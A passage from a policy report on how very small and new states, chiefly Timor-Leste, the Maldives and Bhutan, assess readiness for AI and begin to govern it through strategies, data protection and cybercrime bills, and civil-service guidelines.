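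A poor internet connection is a bigger obstacle to that kind of work. The ITU study gives average speeds of 3.2 megabits per second in Solomon Islands and 5.1 in Timor-Leste, compared with 25.1 in Mongolia. These figures come from sources published in 2022 and 2023, and new cables and satellite services may have raised speeds since then.

Money is harder to measure. The ITU lists eight categories of cost for a national AI programme, including infrastructure, training and audits, but gives no amounts. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile an index for the consultancy Oxford Insights, report that Ethiopia set aside about $7.7 million for AI. That is small for a country of more than 100 million people but equals about an eighth of Tuvalu's yearly output. How long funding lasts also matters. Narayan observes that donors usually work in cycles of two to five years, while building a trusted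 digital institution takes a decade or more. A regulator with three years of donor funding may close just as its staff become good at the job.

### Coordination and diplomacy

The United Nations (2024) lists weak coordination between institutions among the main obstacles to good policymaking in SIDS, even though officials in a small country may all know each other. The Dominican Republic, which has about 11 million people, paid for and built a single online account for citizens, but some government agencies resisted sharing their data. Narayan also describes lead digital agencies that have a formal mandate but lack the staff or authority to carry it out.

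No source counts these failures, but simple arithmetic explains part of the burden. Ten ministries that agree on data sharing pair by pair need 45 agreements, whether they are in Tuvalu or Italy. A common standard adopted by all ten would replace most of those agreements, but somebody with authority over all ten ministries would have to enforce it, which is usually the harder part.

Small states have too few people to send to international meetings. The UN General Assembly alone has six main committees, which often meet at the same time, so a mission of three diplomats has to skip some of them. Technical groups are even harder to staff. Kenya is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Iida and colleagues. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives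 outside the UN. Many of the 118 are large, so size cannot be the only reason. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* adds that a government needs both a seat and the technical staff to make use of it.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The assessment has five dimensions:

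- legal and regulatory
- social and cultural
- economic
- scientific and educational
- technological and infrastructural

A national expert or research institute gathers the answers with UNESCO's support, and a team from government, universities, business and civil society discusses them. The answers include numbers, such as the share of people online, and descriptions, such as how the law treats automated decisions. The process produces a country report with recommendations and does not rank countries.

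Timor-Leste and the Maldives have both gone through readiness assessments. The discussions held for such an assessment may be as useful as its report, because they bring together officials who would otherwise work on AI separately. But they also take up the time of the few people who could be carrying out the recommendations.

The regulation and ethics pillar of UNDP's AI Landscape Assessment now covers whether a country has the tools, safeguards and skills to anticipate and respond to AI risks, according to UNDP's *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme*. This is closer to the concerns of AI safety than UNESCO's broader review of ethics and law. However, both methods depend heavily on documents and officials' accounts, so an interviewer can learn that a ministry has an incident plan but would need a drill to find out whether it works.

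UNDP also carries out Digital Readiness Assessments, which look at digital government in general and cover AI in less detail. Narayan's synthesis of 21 of them, published in May 2026, also draws on earlier UNDP reports and outside research. The 21 places assessed include the Cook Islands and Niue, which global indices tend to leave out, and two territories, Curaçao and the British Virgin Islands.

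Narayan's main finding is that the obstacles are at least as much institutional as technical. Governments can often buy a working system but then fail to redesign the office around it. He also finds that most SIDS cannot independently evaluate the AI systems they use, and that their contracts often leave it unclear who is liable when a system causes harm. UNDP's staff have seen AI enter public offices through everyday software without anyone deciding to adopt it, and a ministry where this happens cannot list all its AI systems or test them.

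Narayan reasonably calls the evidence from the 15 experts he consulted indicative, since they cannot represent 39 states and the synthesis doesn't count how many countries have each problem. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) takes a similar approach, using workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories and giving no ranking. Such studies are useful for finding problems but poorly suited to measuring how common they are.

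### The ITU's search for documents

The ITU's feasibility study is based on 176 published documents about 21 Asia-Pacific countries, which a consultant selected after searching for English-language material from 2015 to 2025. The countries are small islands, landlocked states and least developed countries, so they range from Nauru to Bangladesh. The ITU calls the findings preliminary, and in August 2025 it was still planning consultations in Cambodia and Malaysia.

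The search found national AI policies, some of them drafts, in Bangladesh, Mongolia, Myanmar and Nepal, none of which is small by the World Bank's measure. It found no relevant document for Afghanistan, Kiribati, Solomon Islands or Vanuatu. Most of the other countries had a digital strategy or a project that might involve AI. The study recommends investment in connectivity, training and policy.

The study applies the label "AI-related national policies" loosely to some documents. Tuvalu's entry, for example, is an Asian Development Bank guide to digital health for the whole Pacific. The search covered only English, so it may also have missed documents from countries such as Timor-Leste, whose official languages are Tetum and Portuguese. The study is more useful as a survey of what governments have put online than as a measure of what they can do.

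### What the indices show

The broadest recent ranking is the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, in which Iida and colleagues score 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. It covers every UN member, Palestine and Taiwan, but not Kosovo, the Cook Islands or Niue. The table gives the ranks of some relevant states and their scores out of 100 on four of the pillars.

| Country | Rank | Policy capacity | Infrastructure | Governance | Resilience |
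|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 76.4 |
| Estonia | 21 | 96.0 | 54.3 | 90.0 | 64.4 |
| Montenegro | 100 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 53.8 | 45.0 |
| Vanuatu | 132 | 15.5 | 40.7 | 18.6 | 44.7 |
| Tuvalu | 169 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Timor-Leste | 179 | 4.0 | 24.4 | 3.4 | 23.6 |
| South Sudan | 194 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 4.6 | 22.7 |

Small countries are spread across almost the whole ranking. Luxembourg is 33rd and Malta 39th, while Fiji, at 108th, is the only Pacific island state in the top 130. Eighteen countries score zero on policy capacity, and seven of them have fewer than 1.5 million people: Grenada, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, São Tomé and Príncipe, Suriname and Tuvalu.

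Other indices leave out more countries. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, released in 2024, combines existing data on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation for 174 economies, so it omits at least 19 UN members. The Global Index on Responsible AI covered 138 countries in its first edition.

Missing data can also be mistaken for a low score. The ITU study used Oxford Insights' 2024 index, which had no scores for Micronesia, Nauru, Palau or Tuvalu. But the study's table ranks all four 172nd, together with five other island states, and its text describes the four as having some of the lowest scores. Some of the table's other ranks don't match the scores beside them. It puts the Maldives 91st with 31.4 points and Bhutan 98th with 38.8. A donor who used this table to decide where to spend money could easily choose the wrong countries.

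Oxford Insights published its 2025 index in December and replaced it a month later because some scores and ranks were incorrect. The figures in Antigua News Room's *Antigua and Barbuda Ranked 154th Globally in AI Readiness Across CARICOM* don't match the corrected edition, which ranks the country 147th. Even the corrected edition ranks New Zealand 38th in the text and 37th in the table. A gap of a few places near the bottom of the ranking therefore means very little.

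### Could the government handle an incident?

The policy capacity pillar shows how much an index can reward published plans. Egypt and Serbia score 100 on it and Switzerland scores 39, though few people would expect Switzerland to run public programmes worst of the three. Antigua News Room reports that Oxford Insights credited Jamaica's place in the top 100 to its newly published AI strategy. A strategy can be useful, particularly if it names the office in charge. But it is also the quickest thing for a government to produce, since a consultant can draft one in a few months, and it adds no staff to the cyber response team.

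Measures of infrastructure and resilience have a different weakness, which is that they can rank small states with fragile digital systems above much larger ones. Tuvalu scores slightly higher than Kenya on infrastructure, although the ITU study describes it as almost wholly dependent on satellite links, with about a quarter of its people online. On resilience, Kiribati (41.6) scores higher than Malaysia (38.3), and Vanuatu scores higher than the United Arab Emirates, although Vanuatu's officials spent weeks working with pen and paper after the 2022 cyberattack. Vanuatu may have improved since then, and the resilience pillar also covers social, economic and environmental problems. Still, these scores shouldn't be read as the chance that a government could get its systems running again.

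Australia is the clearest test, because the index scored its resilience shortly before a real AI incident. It received 82.9, one of the highest scores in the world, yet OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sat unread in an inbox for more than a day. One case cannot discredit an index, and Australia would probably still recover faster than Tuvalu, but the score did not reflect this weakness in handling warnings.

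A small government could find its own weak points with less effort. It could send a test warning to its published security address on a weekend and time the reply. It could also try restoring last month's payroll from backup, and ask each ministry to list the AI systems it uses and who can switch each one off. Three officials could do all of this in about a week. The results would show the government what to fix first, though they would not produce a world ranking.

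## What has Timor-Leste done since AI reached its agenda?

Timor-Leste apparently still has no law or official guideline written specifically for AI. Since 2022 its government has adopted a ten-year digital strategy, gone through a UNESCO readiness assessment, joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and asked parliament for authority to write cybersecurity and cybercrime laws. Most of this happened in 2025 and 2026, and more of it concerns cybersecurity than AI.

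### A digital strategy without AI rules

The cabinet backed the strategy, Timor Digital 2032, in December 2022, according to Independente's *Timor-Leste Promises Digital Development Focus to 2032* (2022). ChatGPT had been released a few weeks earlier. The plan's main fields are government services, the economy, health, education and agriculture, according to *Timor Digital 2032*, an abstract in the UN legal database FAOLEX. The slides *AI for Tetun* (2025) list three later studies: a 2023 baseline survey of digital readiness, a 2025 review of municipalities' digital needs and a 2025 evaluation of an awareness programme.

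Accounts differ on whether the strategy mentions AI. Chua and colleagues write that it acknowledges AI as a future enabler, while Vota (2026) writes in *Timor-Leste Youth Are AI-Fluent and AI-Unready at the Same Time* that it does not mention AI. The disagreement is unresolved but matters little for policy, because Chua and colleagues also found no AI safety policy or ethical framework in the strategy. Either way, a ministry would find no guidance there on how to buy or test an AI system.

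The profile of Timor-Leste by Chua and colleagues is still the fullest published account of the country's AI policy, but it draws on limited evidence. They built each country profile mainly around what speakers at their roundtables thought important. The roundtables ran from September 2024 to March 2025, with more than 30 panellists and over 1,000 participants for the whole region. The only contributor they list with a Timorese post is Justo Fernandes, a director of information systems. He was well placed to know what the government was doing, but one official's view is weaker evidence than an audit.

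Two important bills already existed when the roundtables took place. A data protection law had been in draft since 2021, according to Vota, and the Ministry of Justice released a draft cybercrime law in June 2024. Neither had passed by July 2025, when Devpolicy's *Timor-Leste* (2025) described the country's online environment as largely unregulated.

### What 120 people can tell us

UNESCO's readiness assessment came next. Catalpa's *Co-designing Timor-Leste’s Path to Inclusive AI* describes how the firm carried it out with UNESCO, the Ministry of Transport and Communications and TIC Timor, through workshops, focus groups and a session for young people. The assessment recommended more training in digital skills, clear rules on governance and data protection, and continued consultation with communities. These recommendations are close to the "foundations first" advice from the March 2025 roundtable.

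UNESCO's assessment included an online survey of 120 people, of whom 98 percent had heard of AI and 55 percent, or about 66 people, said they used it every day. Vota explains that the survey targeted public servants, professionals, students, teachers, researchers and staff of development agencies. People without internet access could not answer, and people with no interest in AI had little reason to. The 55 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole population, and the margin of error for a random sample of 120, about nine percentage points, does not apply to it.

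A much better survey shows that 55 percent cannot be the national figure. The Asia Foundation's *Tatoli! A Survey of the Timorese People* (2025) sent 68 interviewers to question 1,503 people at home across all 14 municipalities in February 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, district and urban or rural residence. Only 51 percent used the internet, according to Devpolicy. Even if every internet user used AI as often as UNESCO's respondents, about 28 percent of people would use it daily. Devpolicy also cites a lower estimate of internet use, 34.5 percent, which would reduce that to 19 percent. The real share is probably lower still, since UNESCO's respondents had unusually good reasons to use AI.

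The survey is small, but it suggests that many educated, connected Timorese, probably including civil servants, already use AI at work or in their studies. The government should therefore assume that some staff paste official documents into foreign chatbots, even in ministries that have never bought an AI system. It could issue a one-page instruction on what staff may not paste at almost no cost, without waiting for the data protection law.

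The Asia Foundation's survey is the better guide to exposure to fraud. Devpolicy reports that 77 percent of respondents felt somewhat or very confident that they could protect their information online, but only 22 percent said they could recognise a message containing malware. Only 17 percent knew how to report abuse on social media, and 37 percent had posted details such as their address, phone number or date of birth. A fraudster could use an AI model to turn those details into a personalised message to each of these people.

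### ASEAN and a second strategy

Timor-Leste became ASEAN's eleventh member in October 2025. In January 2026 its transport and communications minister, Miguel Manetelu, went to Hanoi for ASEAN's annual meeting of digital ministers. This was the country's first such meeting as a member. *Timor-Leste participates for the first time in the ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting* (2026), from the national news agency Tatoli, calls it the country's first, but Chua and colleagues record that Timor-Leste had attended before as an observer.

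Manetelu told the other ministers that small digital economies face high costs for secure systems, control over their own data and reliable AI rules. He warned that without collective action, there could be an "intelligence divide". He welcomed ASEAN's new AI safety network and supported a regional CERT. Fernandes (2026) writes on his blog that the senior officials' meeting helped prepare for ASEAN's digital plan for 2026 to 2030. Membership thus gave Timor-Leste a say in that plan, but it also gave the same few officials more commitments to read and carry out.

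At home, Manetelu's ministry was already working on a successor to Timor Digital 2032. It held a two-day public consultation in April 2026 on a draft Digital Transformation Strategy for 2026 to 2036, according to Tatoli's *Govt holds public consultation on Timor-Leste’s Digital Transformation Strategy 2026–2036* (2026). Rules for emerging technologies such as AI are only one of the strategy's many themes, alongside rural internet access, digital health, cybersecurity and support for entrepreneurs.

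### The bills reach parliament

The government moved faster on cybersecurity. On 31 July 2026 it asked parliament for a legislative authorisation, which would let it write a set of laws within limits that parliament approves. It needs this permission because the constitution reserves some subjects for parliament, including the definition of crimes. If parliament agrees, the cabinet would still have to adopt the laws.

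Tatoli's *Govt submits proposal to parliament seeking legislative authorisation* (2026) describes a package that would define new digital crimes, set rules for electronic evidence, create a national cybersecurity authority and protect people who report cybercrime. It would also require online services to remove or block illegal content. The package includes some rules on personal data and privacy, but it is unclear whether these would replace the separate data protection law.

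| Document | Last reported step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timor Digital 2032 | Cabinet backing in December 2022 | In force, but due for review |
| Digital Transformation Strategy 2026–2036 | Public consultation in April 2026 | Draft |
| Cybercrime law | Request to parliament in July 2026 | No vote reported |
| Laws on cyberspace security and digital services | Request to parliament in July 2026 | No vote reported |
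| Data protection law | In draft since 2021; some rules included in the July 2026 request | Not known to have passed |
| National AI framework | Mentioned as a goal in August 2026 | No draft reported |

The package would help with several AI risks, although its published summaries do not mention AI. Police could investigate a cloned-voice scam under the same law as any other online fraud, and the new authority could receive warnings from foreign companies. The package would do much less for someone wrongly refused a benefit because of a faulty AI system. That person needs a right to see the data behind the decision and to have an official review it. A good data protection law could provide both, so the data protection draft, the oldest of these drafts, is probably the most important for the government's own use of AI.

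A government can use the power to block content against critics as well as fraudsters. The Timorese research and advocacy group La'o Hamutuk asked parliament in June 2026 to remove criminal defamation from the penal code, and it keeps an English version of the 2024 cybercrime draft on its website. Civil society groups may have less chance to scrutinise the final text in parliament under a legislative authorisation, because parliament votes on the limits and the cabinet writes the details. The proposal provides for judges to oversee measures that restrict people's rights, but how well that works will depend on the wording and on whether the courts have judges who understand digital evidence.

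### The dialogue of August 2026

On 24 August 2026 the government held a two-hour dialogue on AI for its members, as part of a science summit in Dili. Tatoli's *Timor-Leste to host government dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the three guest experts: Jack Dongarra and Torsten Hoefler, who work on high-performance computing, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. All three are distinguished computer scientists, but none is mainly a specialist in regulation or public administration. The agenda was closer to the country's needs and included data quality, cybersecurity, skills and human oversight. Organisers expected the discussion to inform the 2026–2036 strategy, help choose the first uses of AI in government and lead to a national AI framework.

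Prime Minister Xanana Gusmão spoke the same day at the summit's opening. He hoped that AI could help health workers find medical information, advise farmers on crops and disease, and give small businesses skills they could not afford to hire. Tatoli's *Timor-Leste must invest in science and technology, Xanana Gusmão says* (2026) reports his warning that convincing fakes will make fraud easier and that "people may also begin to doubt what is true". Jornal Económico's *Xanana Gusmão afirma que Inteligência Artificial pode ser risco para soberania* (2026) reports that he also complained that AI companies gather humanity's knowledge and sell it back through monthly subscriptions. The accounts of the speech include his concern about dependence on a few companies but no mention of losing control of an advanced system.

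Other Timorese leaders have mostly stressed the opportunities. Five days before the dialogue, President José Ramos-Horta said at the Dili Institute of Technology that the country must embrace AI to remain competitive (Tatoli, *President Ramos-Horta champions AI Education for youth*, 2026). A year earlier, the education minister, Dulce de Jesus Soares, said that AI should improve teaching without replacing teachers (Tatoli, *AI’s digital transformation in education will not replace the role of teachers*, 2025). At a UN briefing in July 2026, Timor-Leste's representatives called for open-source AI and for help building systems that reflect countries' own languages (Tatoli, *Timor-Leste calls for inclusive AI governance at UN briefing*, 2026).

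The government does not appear to have published the dialogue's conclusions, a list of priority uses, an AI framework or the final strategy so far. Three months is a short time for a small administration to produce any of these, so officials may still be writing them. Gusmão spoke about AI again in September, warning young people against depending on it too much, according to CNN Indonesia's *Xanana Gusmau Minta Generasi Muda Waspadai AI* (2026).

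Timor-Leste took firmer steps on cybercrime that autumn. It signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime after the authorities broke up several online fraud centres in the country, as Executive Digest's *Timor-Leste assina Convenção das Nações Unidas Contra o Cibercrime* (2026) reported on 28 September. The convention should make it easier to obtain electronic evidence from other countries, but Timor-Leste still has to ratify it. In late November a Portuguese minister, António Leitão Amaro, offered to share his country's experience of putting cybersecurity law into practice, according to Observador's *Timor-Leste quer apoio de Portugal para modernização da Imprensa Nacional e cibersegurança* (2026). Portugal's advice could save time, because Timor-Leste writes its laws in Portuguese and the two countries have similar legal traditions.

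### Who does the work

Two groups of officials with overlapping work are responsible for this. The Ministry of Transport and Communications is writing the new digital strategy with TIC Timor, the IT agency set up in 2017. The Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the department that supports the cabinet, has led work on the cybersecurity laws and organised the AI dialogue.

Gusmão tried to bring the two together on 6 August 2026 by creating an interministerial committee on cybersecurity and digital services. It replaced a group from October 2025 that had focused mainly on the country's new submarine internet cable. Agio Pereira, the minister who heads the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, chairs the committee, and Manetelu is his deputy. The head of the intelligence service coordinates the technical work, and TIC Timor's director assists him.

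The committee's founding order, Jornal da República's *Despacho N.º 11/PM/VIII/2026* (2026), does not mention AI, but much of it would apply to AI systems. The committee must propose common checks on companies that sell digital systems to the state, including who owns them, where they keep data and who can access the systems. It must also keep a register of digital projects and foreign aid, and write procedures for handling cyber incidents. If the register included a column for AI, the government would have a list of the AI systems it is using or about to buy, which few small states have.

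The committee has two weaknesses. It cannot carry out projects or take over the work of ministries, and its members get no extra pay, so its influence will depend on busy people attending each month. Its membership also leans towards security. Four of the six officials who sit beside the five ministers come from intelligence, police or financial crime bodies, while the health, education and social solidarity ministries have no seat. Those ministries hold some of the most sensitive records and are likely to want AI for decisions about patients, pupils and benefits. The committee can invite them to its meetings, and should do so before it settles the common standards.

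Foreign partners do a large part of the work. In May 2026, Australian officials presented an analysis by the consultancy Scyne Advisory of gaps in the country's cybersecurity. Pereira replied that the planned laws already covered many of its recommendations, according to Tatoli's *Timor-Leste and Australia discuss cybersecurity and digital protection measures* (2026). Days later he discussed AI and cyber incident response with the Tony Blair Institute, a London-based organisation that advises governments, according to Tatoli's *Govt and the Tony Blair Institute examine digital transformation and cybersecurity* (2026). The European Union is funding a three-year, €3 million project on digital government that UNDP runs, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

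One of the most concrete results is a website for checking official documents, which opened in June 2026 with technical help from Cambodia, itself not a leader in AI policy (AKP, *Cambodia-Assisted Digital Verification Portal Launched in Timor-Leste*). It began with driving licences, and AKP reports that the two governments plan to add civil registration and school documents. The site gives employers a way to check a certificate that a forger could now produce in minutes, though it does not address AI directly.

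So many partners can also pull a small administration in different directions. Under its founding order, the committee is meant to prevent incompatible standards, overlapping projects and competition for influence inside the civil service. Tatoli's *Government establishes Interministerial Committee on Cybersecurity and the Digitalisation of State Services* (2026) reports that offers of help must now go through a political and strategic assessment. The assessment is sensible for large systems, but it could delay small, useful offers such as a week's training for the people who respond to security warnings.

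Universities and companies play a minor part. Chua and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, the national university and the telecoms company Telkomcel had begun to explore AI through workshops and start-up competitions. They considered civil society more important for governance and named NGO Forum Timor-Leste and La'o Hamutuk. Neither group has a regulator's powers, but both can read a bill closely and ask difficult questions about it. Because the country has few specialists, this will be much of the scrutiny a new law gets.

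### Public services in Tetum

AI models have little Tetum text to learn from. Tetum writers may use a Portuguese loanword, an Indonesian one or an older Tetum word for the same thing, and spellings vary. According to Vota, UNESCO's assessment warned that competing AI models, each trained on different text, could fragment the language further. A public service's chatbot and printed form could then use different names for the same benefit, leading an applicant to think they are two benefits.

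Translation is the most obvious use of AI, because the state publishes its laws in Portuguese and much technical material is in English. Local projects have also achieved the most in translation. Tetun.org, a translation service built for Tetum, has 70,000 users a month, equal to about five percent of the population, though some may live abroad. Vota reports that users translate more than a million documents a month, mostly from English into Tetum. Google added Tetum to its translation service in 2024.

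These numbers show large demand for translation but don't measure its accuracy. Errors in translations from English into Tetum are harder to catch because the readers who need them often cannot check the original. A dosage instruction that has lost the word "not" can still read smoothly. Ministries can reasonably use machine translation for first drafts, but a person who reads both languages should check anything about medicine, money or legal rights before it is published.

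Vota urges the National Institute of Linguistics to build Tetum datasets as a public resource, because he thinks no foreign laboratory will build them. Google's addition of Tetum suggests he is slightly too pessimistic. However, a foreign company has no particular reason to learn the correct Tetum name for a land title or a disability payment. The government could publish an agreed glossary of such terms and the documents it has already translated and checked. Tetun.org, Google and any other developer could then use them, and ministries could test any system against them before buying it.

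## How have other very small and new states begun to govern AI?

Most very small and new states have begun with documents that don't need parliament's approval. Bhutan wrote a guideline for its civil servants and then a national strategy. The Maldives went through a UNESCO assessment and announced an AI law, but its firmest rules so far cover only the public prosecutors' office. Samoa is still working on general digital policy, while Montenegro and Kosovo will adopt the European Union's AI rules if they join. Very little of this work concerns frontier AI.

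### The Maldives: an assessment and a promised law

The Maldives, an island country of about half a million people, began by assessing its readiness for AI. A steering committee from several sectors worked with UNESCO for ten months on a report, which the government launched on 31 July 2025, according to MV+'s *Maldives Launches First Artificial Intelligence Readiness Report* (2025). No other South Asian country had published one. MV+'s *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* summarises the findings. The country had no AI law, its data protection bill was still a draft, and officials had not finished an AI masterplan for 2025 to 2035. In the outer islands, 70 percent of schools lacked adequate technical support.

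The report also put the Maldives 177th of 194 countries in the ITU's cybersecurity index. That rank probably comes from the 2020 edition, because the ITU's 2024 edition sorts countries into tiers instead of ranking them. The rank is therefore weak evidence about the country's defences today.

UNESCO's main recommendations were to finish the masterplan, write policies against discrimination by AI, set up task forces for particular sectors and educate the public. On 21 April 2026, MV+'s *President Muizzu Announces New AI Law* (2026) reported that President Mohamed Muizzu, answering questions at a press conference, had promised parliament a general AI bill and bills on digital transformation, digital identity and cybersecurity. Two weeks later, his attorney general said the government was preparing 12 bills, including one on personal data, according to MV+'s *Government Preparing 12 Bills for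 Parliament, Attorney General Says* (2026).

| Bill | Last reported step |
|---|---|
| Personal data protection | Submitted to parliament on 11 May 2026 |
| Digital transformation | Submitted on 15 June, sent to committee in early July |
| Digital identity | Submitted on 15 June, sent to committee in early July |
| AI | Announced in April, not on parliament's public list on 6 December |

MV+'s *Personal Data Protection Bill Submitted to Parliament* (2026) gives the date for the data protection bill. Shaaleen (2026) reports in *Parliament sends Maldives 2.0 and Digital Identity bills for committee review* that members accepted the other two unanimously. In *South Asia’s smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (2026), the former minister Mohamed Shareef writes that the AI bill was still not on the list more than seven months after the president's promise.

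The delay may do less harm than it seems. The data protection bill would set duties for anyone who processes personal records and rules for sending those records abroad, and both would apply to many AI systems. If an AI law passed first, legislators would have to write separate rules on personal data for it or leave them out.

The Maldives' digital transformation bill matters for AI because it would establish the Maldives Digital Service. In a feature on the Maldives AI Lab, a national centre that opened on 18 May 2026, Shakir (2026) names this agency as the Lab's regulator. But the bill reached parliament four weeks after the Lab opened. MV+'s *Government Introduces Maldives 2.0 Digital Transformation Bill to Parliament* (2026) reports that the agency would answer to a minister and also run the state's IT services and networks. The agency would therefore regulate a centre that builds tools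 for systems the agency itself runs. In the debate, one member of parliament who supported the bill asked whether the country had the technical capacity to run a secure national system. Another complained that citizens had no clear way to refuse the sharing of their data.

### A public vote on which AI to build first

The AI Lab aims to put 25 AI uses into government service by the end of 2028. Its operators, the Maldives Innovation and Digital Company (MINDCo) and the Bank of Maldives, asked the public to help decide the order of the uses. Five institutions proposed 23 uses between them. People could vote for seven days from 17 May on a website in Dhivehi, the national language, or English. The organisers verified votes by text message.

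According to Shakir (2026), an expert jury supplied 40 percent of each project's score, the audience at a four-day event in the capital 30 percent, and the online public 30 percent. Online voters could therefore change the order, but only if they strongly preferred one project. Suppose each group scores projects out of 100. A project with 80 from the jury, 80 from the audience and 40 from the public gets 68 points, while one with 60, 60 and 90 gets 69. The public's 50-point preference for the second project outweighs the other two groups' 20-point preference for the first.

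The timetable further limited the public's influence. The event ended with two days of programming, on 20 and 21 May, when teams were to build prototypes of the highest-ranked ideas. If everything ran to schedule, the online vote still had about three days left, so the teams must have worked from a provisional ranking.

Voters could not reject a project, because MINDCo said it would eventually build every use that reached the first wave and the score only set the order. The vote was therefore a reasonable way to learn which services people want, but it was poorly suited to finding out which ones worry them. The priority sectors included social security and health care, where a faulty system can stop a payment or misdirect a patient. At no extra cost, the ballot could also have asked which of these uses should always be decided by a human, which would have given the future regulator evidence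 of where people want human control.

Shareef looked for final results and for any account of which systems have since gone into service, but found neither. The organisers had said their single voting platform would leave a traceable record of each decision, so publishing the ranking should be easy.

### Rules for one prosecution service

The most detailed AI rules in the Maldives come from its Prosecutor General's Office. When Abbas Shareef became prosecutor general two years ago, the office had none. In May 2026 his team surveyed the office's readiness for AI. Staff's willingness to use AI scored 81 out of 100, but their confidence that the office had guidance on responsible use scored only 52. Shareef told Thian (2026), in *How the Maldives' Prosecutor General wrote its AI policy*, that live cases were no place to learn "basic governance lessons".

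The office launched its framework in August. It sets nine principles for every use of AI, along with rules on where case information may go and how much human oversight each kind of tool needs. A separate register records the assessment, approval and conditions for each tool, so the office can add a tool without rewriting the framework. A high-risk use must pass a committee and get separate approval from the people responsible for data, security and prosecutions. The prosecutor general must then approve it in writing, because he wants everyone to know who is accountable if it goes wrong.

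The framework also requires prosecutors who rely on AI-assisted work in court to disclose it and identify the tool, its version, the relevant prompts and the human checks. The office must keep both the original material and the processed version. A defence lawyer could then ask, for example, whether a program that cleaned up a recording had altered a word.

All this is still untested. The office awarded its first AI contract on 26 August to a Maldivian company, which will draw on some foreign technology, but when Thian interviewed the prosecutor general, the office was not using AI on live cases. The rules also apply only to the office. Police can process evidence with whatever tools they like, and prosecutors can only decide how to treat what they receive. Talks with the police and courts have begun. The office sensibly measures success by staff's confidence in the guidance, which it wants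 to raise from 52 to at least 75, and it will not count wider use of AI as success without that increase.

### Bhutan: a guideline first, then a strategy

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of about 800,000 people, also began with rules for government staff. Its civil service commission and digital agency wrote the *Gen AI usage Guideline* (GovTech Agency, 2025) in March 2025, several months before the national strategy. The guideline is meant to help civil servants use generative AI while protecting personal information and the national interest, according to *New AI guidelines for Bhutan's civil servants* (Asia News Network, 2025). Timor-Leste apparently still lacks such a guideline.

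After a survey found large gaps in the AI skills of Bhutan's civil servants, the commission recommended compulsory training at three levels, from basic literacy to running AI projects (The Star, *AI skills gap in Bhutan’s civil service shows urgent training need*, 2025). It wants the courses to cover ethics and data privacy and to match the guideline.

The strategy itself, GovTech Agency's *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025), is much broader. It proposes using AI in eight areas, from livestock and tourism to medical diagnosis and the restoration of murals, under the country's philosophy of Gross National Happiness. The agency acknowledges that Bhutan has no dedicated AI budget, only a few servers with the chips AI needs, and no comprehensive mechanism for oversight or accountability. The country also has no measures against bias, deepfakes or breaches of privacy.

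To fill these gaps, the agency proposes a national AI governing body, ethical guidelines, a data governance framework and a review of existing laws. The cabinet secretary approved a data framework on 10 July 2025, in a letter published as the National Statistics Bureau's *Approval of the National Data Governance Framework* (2025). The strategy still lists developing one as a future task, so that passage probably predates the approval. GovTech Agency's website also now lists a document called "Ethical and Responsible AI Guidelines 2026". The strategy has no approval date, so its formal status is unclear.

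All of these are soft law. *AI Governance In South Asia*, by CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds that Bhutan and the four other countries it covers have no separate AI law and no immediate plans for one. They adapt older laws and issue guidelines instead.

One of Bhutan's targets could conflict with its caution. The government wants to reach the fourth level of an AI maturity scale from Gartner, a business research company, by the end of the current five-year plan. The strategy defines that level as sustained, "enterprise-wide" use of AI with measurable business value. A ministry can meet this target by using more AI, even if no one checks it. The planned uses include a system to monitor cities for public safety and traffic, which would need the oversight body that Bhutan did not yet have. The agency does plan to review its actions every year, and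 could then notice if AI use has outpaced supervision.

### A national platform on rented models

Bhutan's most ambitious technical project is a national AI platform. Its developer is DHI InnoTech, the innovation arm of Druk Holding and Investments, which manages the state's commercial holdings. DHI InnoTech's *Bhutan LLM* describes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a "data lake" that would gather national datasets in one place. Programs built on them would analyse policy, answer officials' questions and serve the public.

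The prototype sends each request over the internet to a leading AI provider's model, and the provider charges for each answer. DHI InnoTech says a later move to domestic hardware depends on funding. Starting this way makes sense because Bhutan has few suitable chips, and renting a model lets the developers find out whether officials want the service before anyone buys equipment. However, anything an official puts into a request leaves the country unless the developers filter it out first.

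DHI InnoTech estimates that domestic hardware would cost between $500,000 and $1 million. That would probably buy two or three powerful AI servers, enough to run an existing model that has been released for download. Training a frontier model would cost far more. Without this money, the platform will stay on foreign cloud services.

Even the domestic version would leave Bhutan dependent on foreign chips and most likely on a foreign base model. But nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model overnight, which is how users of Claude Fable 5 lost access in June 2026. The modular design that DHI InnoTech plans could give some of the same protection more cheaply, by letting the developers replace one rented model with another. Domestic hardware would not make the answers correct, so an official who asks about land law would still need somebody to have checked the model's answers against the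 actual law.

The platform is separate from a much larger plan for data centres in Bhutan. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Tshering Tobgay offered Bhutan's hydropower and Gelephu Mindfulness City, a special region on the Indian border, as a base for data centres. On 20 June the city's authority signed a letter of intent with SATO, a small Canadian company. Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) reports that the letter reserves 100 megawatts of power, starting with 5 and possibly growing to 500.

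The project still needs financing, board approval and binding contracts, which the two sides hope to secure within a year. There is reason for doubt, because SATO's only comparable site, a 20-megawatt facility in Quebec, was built to mine bitcoin, and the company was losing money in early 2026. SATO's intended customers are in India and the rest of South Asia. The national platform's few servers would need about one percent of even the first phase's power, so a contract that set aside a small share of the computing for public use would cost SATO little. Bhutan News Network mentions no such term.

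### Samoa and the newer states

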